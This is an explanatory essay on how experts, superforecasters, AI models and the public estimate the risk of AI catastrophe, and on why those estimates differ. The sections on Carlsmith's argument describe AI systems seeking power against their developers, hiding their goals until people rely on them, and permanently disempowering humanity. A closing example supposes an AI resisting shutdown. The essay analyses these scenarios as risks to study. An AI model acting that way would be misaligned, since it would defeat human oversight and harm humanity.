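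It is harder to tell whether the two groups still differ about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for it. Agreeing about AI progress would probably not have closed the gap between the groups by itself, because in 2022 the experts' estimates of extinction risk were still three to six times as high as the other group's when both assumed that powerful AI would arrive.

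The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the human experts' forecasts for all three dates. The models' forecasts also varied. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The institute notes that in July a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. That is a reason to take the models about as seriously as superforecasters, but for both it is uncertain whether skill on questions that can be scored carries over to forecasting an AI catastrophe.

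### People who work on the risk

People who work on preventing AI catastrophe give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

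The question is broader than the tournament's because it includes disempowerment, and some respondents said this made a big difference. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if present-day humans are gone. Another took it to mean a future in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. Some of the gap between the AI experts' 3% and the safety leaders' 25% therefore comes from the question rather than the kind of people asked.

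Attendees also expected powerful AI much sooner than the panel did. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, even though their definition, unlike the panel's, covered physical jobs. But attendees with earlier dates gave only slightly higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

### How people come to be in the sample

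The summit's organisers warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved their attention. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to spend a career on it. This selection can produce a high median even if nobody in the field reasons badly. Suppose that, among 10,000 equally well-informed researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 25% and the other 9,000 put it at 1%. If 30% of the first group and 1% of the second go into safety work, the safety field will have 300 members who put the risk at 25% and 90 who put it at 1%. Its median will be 25%, while the median for all 10,000 is 1%.

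Invitations can narrow a group further. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers chose attendees partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, gave them influential essays from that cluster, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted the point about the cluster but thought the essays had little effect, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Estimates can differ widely when researchers deliberately choose people for their opinions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, whose median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20% respectively.

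None of this shows that the safety researchers are wrong. Some of them may have started out unconcerned and become worried because of what they learned, and as a group they have probably spent more time on the problem than anyone else. A poll taken after people have chosen their careers can't show which of them were already worried when they entered the field. To find out, researchers would have to poll the same people before they chose a career and again some years later.

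Sceptics are often missing from the figures because they decline to give a probability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has refused to name an exact one and says only that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, calls extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a number. The blog *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody should make such forecasts. For similar reasons, Dreyfus and Dietterich turned down the surveys they were sent. A collection of published estimates will therefore contain too few low ones. The effect on the median depends on how many sceptics are missing, not on how low their estimates would have been.

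When sceptics give a figure, it can sound absurd to people used to hearing 10% or 20%. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, pressed for a number, put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Readers on LessWrong were incredulous, but at least a tenth of the superforecasters in the tournament gave an estimate that low or lower for 2100.

Both of these effects push published estimates up, but selection may also pull the superforecasters' figures down. People earn that title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and on many such questions, predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. A group selected this way may include many people whose forecasting habits work well in ordinary times but poorly when something unprecedented is coming. Hadshar, more cautiously, says there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to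 technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike those of the past.

### A much lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on a much wider range of people and produced far more alarming numbers. In late 2025 the team put three rounds of questions to 272 experts, including university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists see a summary of the group's answers after each round and may then revise their own. The experts gave each of 18 risks, out of 24, at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies add no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective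 precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures are very different from the panel's 0.3% for the same date, but they use a much broader definition of catastrophe. The MIT team's definition could be met by just over a million deaths, less than 1/800 of the toll that the panel's definition requires. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that a total surveillance state, the worldwide collapse of democracy or financial losses of $100 billion also qualified for the top level of the severity scale, even without any deaths. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest rating.

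The panel's question about smaller disasters uses the same financial threshold, so it makes a fairer comparison. The panel's experts gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together, these answers imply a probability of roughly 16% by 2031. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. But the risks are not independent, because a single cyberattack could fall under several headings, so the combined figure could be far lower. The MIT figures are also means rather than medians, and they include political and social harms that the panel's question leaves out. Some real difference of opinion may remain, but the published numbers are not enough to measure it.

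News reports of a risk estimate can easily leave out how the study defined the risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened its report on the study with a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or doing harm "that could kill millions". But millions of deaths were only one way to reach the top of the study's scale. An expert who expected an enormously expensive cyberattack that killed no one would have contributed to the same figure.

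## How question wording changes the answer, and what public polls measure

The answer format, like the definition of disaster, can change the result enormously. Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public. It asked them about extinction twice, in different formats, and the median answer in the second format was less than a hundred-thousandth of the median in the first.

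### Percentages and odds

The respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a summary Williams co-wrote with the institute. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says this result initially made him wonder whether his team had learned anything by asking the specialists.

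The researchers then gave the same group a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, which is less likely than the newborn becoming president, and the median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million. People who cite the experiment sometimes mix up these two figures. When the group had answered in percentages, its median for extinction was 5%.

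The institute had changed both the answer format and the examples people saw beforehand. Either could have lowered the numbers, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high. A clean test would randomly divide new respondents into four groups, using percentages or odds, with or without examples. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested a similar test, in which one group would see rare events written as percentages and another would see common events written as odds.

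Earlier research suggests that both changes mattered. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, had people estimate the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people other risks for comparison did not weaken this effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. But they did not make people's numbers agree better with the ratings they gave on other scales, so there is no sign that the comparisons helped people report their beliefs more accurately.

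People probably overestimate small quantities when asked to give them as percentages. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) reproduces the results of a YouGov poll that asked Americans what share of the population belongs to various groups. The median guess was 24% for gay and lesbian people and 28% for atheists, when the true figure for each was about 3%. Forecasting is a different task, but it also requires people to place a small number on a scale that runs to 100.

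Asking for odds may push answers the other way. Psychologists have found that people tend to think a risk is higher when it is written as "1 in 12" than as "3 in 36", which Pighin (2023) calls the 1-in-X effect. If "1 in 1,000" already sounds alarming, someone who is only slightly worried may choose a much larger X, and so give a lower estimate.

The lower answer isn't obviously better, either. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as an asteroid or a volcanic eruption, at 0.0043%, or about one in 23,000. The public's figure was about 650 times lower, even though it covered all causes. In a further survey, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely", with no particular probability in mind.

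The relative size of the estimates changed much less than their absolute size. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. The public may therefore have a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats to humanity, but little idea of how large any of these threats is.

### Would experts change their answers too?

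When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. A staff member, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' estimate by a factor one-thousandth as large as the public's, their 3% would become 0.005%.

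The median answer in AI Impacts' own survey of AI researchers was 5%, and Grace thinks it unlikely that they meant something far smaller. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant tiny probabilities. If careful thought led people to tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have given lower estimates than the rest, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that even if it is common, the answers in odds might not be more reliable.

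The public's median for extinction was also 5%, but the same people later gave one in 15 million. People can evidently write 5% without being committed to a figure near it, which weakens the point about whole numbers. The argument from careful thought also has a gap, because researchers who read a lot about AI risk also read other people's percentages and may repeat them.

The tournament provides better evidence that specialists would not react as the public did. Its superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, and its AI experts gave 0.02%. People who give such numbers don't feel limited to whole percentages, so a drop as large as the public's is unlikely in either group. A smaller effect is harder to rule out, especially among the researchers in Grace's survey, who answered without practice or discussion.

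Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013) point out in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that risk researchers have no standard way of measuring a person's subjective probability. Researchers can compare question formats by asking about known risks, such as an American's chance of dying from a bee sting. In 2024 Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others. A contributor to the forum discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* proposes asking respondents first for a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure.

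### Anchors, round numbers and dates

The respondents who picked the lowest number on the list may have been influenced by anchoring, a bias in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Other people's published estimates can have the same effect. Karger recalls experts in the tournament who said they were basing their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at about 10%, but his figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than the extinction the tournament asked about. Deferring to someone who has studied a question for years can be reasonable, but if ten experts all start from Ord's number, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently.

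People also prefer round numbers. Open questions about probability in health surveys draw many answers of "fifty-fifty", and *Measuring subjective probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) found fewer of them when respondents used a visual scale. Some people also round small probabilities down to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 tournament participants gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI by 2100. Taken literally, this means that no evidence could change their minds, because updating a probability of zero always gives zero. They more likely meant that the risk was negligible.

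Rounding can make a small difference of opinion look large. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 5% on the general question and 10% on the question about loss of control, but 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the first and 51% did on the second. Respondents tend to choose 5% or 10% rather than a number in between, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. Rounding can also hide real change. The share of respondents who answer 10% could rise from 30% to 49% without moving a median of 5%.

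Some people may be reporting a general level of worry that depends little on how large the disaster is or when it would happen, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. Grace's results are consistent with this, because the median was 5% whether the question covered the next 100 years or all of the future. But a respondent could reasonably give the same answer to both questions if they thought AI would either destroy humanity within a century or never do so.

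People who consider several outcomes and dates together distinguish between them. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction far more likely by 2100 than by 2030, and a catastrophe by 2100 four times as likely as extinction. The date also mattered a great deal in the institute's later project with sceptics and worried participants. The two groups' estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of more than 100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute also asked both groups about the next 1,000 years, in a question that covered extinction caused by AI and disasters in which AI at least halves the population and makes life much worse. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried participants 40%, so a pollster who asked only this question might have concluded that the two groups nearly agreed.

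### Predicting other people's opinions

In 2025 a dispute arose over a survey percentage that readers took as the answer to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute had given its expert panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, but did not directly ask how likely each scenario was. For rapid progress, the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the accompanying announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, both presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

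Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One gave the example of an election candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote and has a 90% chance of winning. The vote share and the probability would match if the panellists were certain to agree on the right answer in 2030 and each expert reported the average vote they expected. If the panellists might disagree, the two can differ. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and that 10% will choose it even if it hasn't. An expected vote of 23% then corresponds to a probability of rapid progress of about 16%. If the expert expects more panellists to choose wrongly, with votes of 80% and 20%, the same 23% corresponds to a probability of 5%.

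By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both texts to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors still defended the design, arguing that the panel's eventual verdict lets the institute score predictions and pay people for accurate ones, and that the combined judgement of many experts should be a fair guide to what happened. Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that respondents had no lower option. The author replied that people who expected even less could still pick it as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level.

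The institute asked for the panel's estimates of catastrophe separately, so they don't depend on this question. But the error matters to anyone who wants to combine the estimates for rapid and slow progress into an overall risk. That requires knowing how likely experts think each scenario is, which we can't learn from the predicted votes.

### What polls of the public measure

Most pollsters ask the public to describe the risk in words instead of numbers. In September 2026, Politico polled more than 2,000 American adults on the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds called it at least "moderate", including 17% who were "almost certain", while 22% thought there was very little risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Answers did not depend much on politics, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing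 at least a moderate chance.

"Moderate" does not correspond to any fixed number, and many people would call a 5% chance of a plane crash far more than moderate. Karger cites Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission told an interviewer that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the probability at about 15%. Someone can also be almost certain that AI "could" destroy humanity and still doubt that it will. The poll therefore does not show that two thirds of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity.

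A majority can choose an alarming word for the risk even when the median probability is low. Suppose that of 100 people, 34 put the risk of extinction at 0.5%, 33 at 3% and 33 at 20%. If they all consider 3% a moderate chance for something as terrible as extinction, 66 of them will tell a pollster that the chance is at least moderate. The median is still 3%, and nobody thinks extinction is more likely than not.

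When members of the public do give numbers, those numbers tend to be far lower than a headline about the Politico poll might suggest. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% in the 2022 survey, although that question had a deadline, the respondents were all graduates and opinion may have changed since. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance to an AI disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. AI destroying humanity by then would count as such a disaster, so anyone who answers consistently must think it no more likely, and presumably much less likely.

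Other polls measure worry or priorities, not estimates of likelihood. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). How much people worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a parent may worry more about a 1% risk to a child's life than about a 50% risk of a cold. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone can agree with that and still think there is almost no chance of losing control.

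*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart. YouGov, polling for CBS News, simply asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development. Quinnipiac University offered the options of stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated". In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll, probably because a temporary halt with a stated purpose is easier to support.

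| Poll | What people were asked about | Kind of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, follow-up | The same, after examples of rare events | Odds | Median 1 in 30 million |
| Politico, September 2026 | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Likelihood in words | About two thirds at least "moderate" |
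| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Government keeping AI under human control | Importance | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development | Opinion of the present | 64% "too fast" |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | What AI companies should do about their speed | Preferred action | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | The same, with a pause for safety evaluation | Preferred action | 77% slow down or stop |

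Some of the 22-point gap between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls may come from how each pollster found its respondents. AP-NORC and The Economist/YouGov asked very similar questions about whether AI was developing or advancing too fast, within about a week of each other, and got 64% and 71%. The Economist/YouGov poll covered only registered voters, which may account for some of that difference. The gap between CBS and Quinnipiac is three times as large, so the difference in wording probably explains much of it.

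### An audience at Harvard

The highest median in any of these surveys of the public comes from the audience at a book talk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before the talk. Kestin and Soares adapted the question from Grace's survey, in which the median AI researcher answered 5%.

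The researchers made two changes that could have raised the answers. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so respondents had to leave out any protection they expected from new laws. They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges. Only one range was below 5%, and the tournament's median superforecaster and median AI expert would both have had to choose it. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have appealed to people who had no idea.

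But the median was probably high mainly because of who came. People who find the idea absurd are likely to skip a talk with a title like that. Answers to another question in the survey give some evidence of this. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using the exact wording of a 2023 public statement, which other pollsters had also used. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience was not typical of Harvard students, since it included only four undergraduates and more than half worked outside academia. Some of the difference may be due to the date, because AI had advanced a great deal by 2026.

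Knowing more about the subject does not seem to explain the high estimates. People who had heard little about the arguments beforehand started with much the same estimates as those who had heard a great deal. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though these numbers are too small to establish a pattern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after hearing a speaker argue for them.

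## The judgements behind a high or a low estimate

Few people who give a probability of AI catastrophe show how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems whose goals differ from what they intended, and the systems take power from humanity to achieve those goals. Carlsmith divides this route into six steps, estimates the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results.

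### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gives a 65% chance that building them will be possible and affordable by 2070. If it is, he gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, because many useful jobs seem to require planning. The other 20% mainly reflects the possibility that collections of narrower systems could do those jobs instead.

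The next step is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and they don't directly choose or understand the goals that result. A system might also hide its goals until people are relying on it. But developers can test systems, restrict what the systems can do and reject those that misbehave. A system with imperfect goals may do no harm if it is never in a situation where it would try to take power.

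If alignment is that hard, Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that AI systems will seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects the least careful developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest, even though companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent such losses and smaller failures would probably have warned them. He then gives a 40% chance that the failures will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe.

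The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of two imaginary readers.

| Step, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | More worried reader | Less worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 60% | 20% |
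| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **20%** | **0.5%** |

The two readers differ by at most a factor of three on any step, and each might find the other's answers reasonable. But these moderate differences multiply, so their totals differ by a factor of about forty. Alignment and the loss of power contribute most, with a factor of three each and nine together.

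Feasibility matters less than people often assume. Even someone certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise Carlsmith's total only to 8% if they kept his other figures. Timing matters much more when the deadline is close. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years, but considered the current risk low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Someone who expected slower AI progress but otherwise agreed with Hubinger could give a far lower figure for the same decade.

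Carlsmith treats his own 5% as unstable. When he entered the lowest and highest figures he found plausible for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments he had in mind. In May 2022 he announced that it had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six steps.

### Where the estimates part

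Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the same six steps and collected their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith compares their medians with his original figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters were more worried than he was about the early steps, with median probabilities of 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives and 58% for the difficulty of alignment. They gave only 25% to a trillion dollars of damage, 5% to the loss of human power and 40% to that loss being an existential catastrophe.

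Multiplied together, the superforecasters' first three figures give a 42% chance that people will have strong incentives to build such systems and great difficulty making them safe, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their last three give only a 0.5% chance that this situation will end in existential catastrophe, compared with his 25%.

Their 40% for the final step also reflects a difference in values. Carlsmith points out that whether permanent rule by AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely a philosophical question, which skill at forecasting does little to answer.

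Thorstad's estimate of one in five million came mostly from two steps. He gave a 0.1% chance that alignment would be as hard as Carlsmith describes, and a 0.5% chance that any resulting failures would permanently disempower humanity. One argument for expecting such failures is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results on this point.

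People also disagree about whether society would correct its mistakes in time. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, expects society to fail to act on any warning. He notes that Covid-19 did about $10 trillion of damage and predicts that governments will still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also doubts that a warning on that scale will come, because an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found this last point plausible enough to consider raising his 40% estimate for the loss of human power. But he also notes that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, though much smaller disasters, led some countries to cut back on nuclear power.

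A similar disagreement appeared in September 2026, after another Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of runaway AI. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), security experts argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic, which assumes that control has not yet been irreversibly lost.

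### Whether a long chain biases the answer

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of all six steps, their median was 1%. Multiplying their medians for the separate steps gives 0.2%. The product of the medians need not equal the median for all six steps together, but the gap is also consistent with a common objection to arguments with many steps, which is that multiplying the estimates tends to give too low a total.

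Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of several steps tends to produce a low number whatever the subject. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which yields 12.5% after three steps and 1.6% after six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence.

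In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked the correlation between the stages, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the later ones.

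The steps towards an AI catastrophe may be correlated in the same way. Suppose governments are equally likely to be good or bad at handling AI, and that each of two dangerous steps has a 20% chance under good governments and an 80% chance under bad ones. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 34%, not the 25% you get by multiplying those figures. This is because if one step happens, governments are probably bad at handling AI, so the chance of the other rises to 68%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, because each of his figures assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people may not fully imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already gone wrong.

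A chain also leaves out disasters that skip a step. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his total is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

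Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, when survival may require just as many. He sketches an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% results in a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly argues that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks that asking only how humanity might avoid catastrophe leads people to underestimate the risk.

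Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. For example, it would have some chance even with less than 20 years to prepare. He also defends splitting an argument into steps, because some outcomes really do need many things to happen and so shouldn't be given a high probability, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that treating a complicated claim as a single step can hide how much it requires. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three steps, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

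Soares's figures suggest that the bias is real but small compared with the disagreement. He gave the three steps of the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated Carlsmith's six steps, his total was 69%, which is eight percentage points lower but still 64 points above Carlsmith's 5%. Most of the gap between them therefore comes from what they believe about AI and society.

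### Base rates and a new kind of agent

Some of those beliefs depend on where a person starts before considering any detailed argument. Sceptics usually start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so natural hazards very probably have well below a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given century. No technology has come close to killing everyone either. Large changes have usually taken long enough for people to respond, and killing every human would require success everywhere, including against people trying to prevent it.

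Sceptics can also point to the poor record of detailed predictions. Carlsmith himself says that his argument feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He thinks that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than did, and he cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's examples of dire nuclear predictions that proved false. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its project with sceptics and worried participants argues that if a long argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to outweigh the fact that such arguments are usually wrong.

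Ignorance doesn't justify a moderate probability either. In an example from titotal, someone who knows little about volcanoes modestly gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Someone who has no idea how AI could kill everyone might say 5% for the same reason and be just as wrong.

The worried side's best argument is that the base rates come from a different kind of threat. Past technologies were tools, and humanity has never shared the planet with agents more capable than itself. Worried participants in the institute's project preferred as a precedent the arrival of humans on most continents, which often led to the extinction of large mammals. Carlsmith adds that ordinary disasters are passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread. An AI system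 seeking power would work against attempts to stop it, so society's success in controlling earlier technologies may be a poor guide.

Comparisons between species have weaknesses too. A popular version of the argument holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith objects that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He thinks it matters more that people will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The comparison is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it cannot be used to estimate its probability.

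Base rates cannot give a precise estimate of extinction risk from AI. titotal illustrates the problem with terrorism, for which there is far better data. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular pattern in the number of deaths. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. But such an attack would be far larger than any on record, and a slight departure from the pattern could make the result a thousand times smaller. The same calculation for AI would probably give an extremely low number, but it would apply to today's systems, while people are mostly worried about future ones.

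Failed predictions of extinction are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so anyone looking back will find only failures. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test, because people would survive to see them come true.

A person's initial estimate of the risk can matter more than the evidence they later see. Suppose two people learn that an AI system resisted being shut down, and both think this is ten times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. Although they agree on the strength of the evidence, the one who started at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and the one who started at 25% should move to about 77%.

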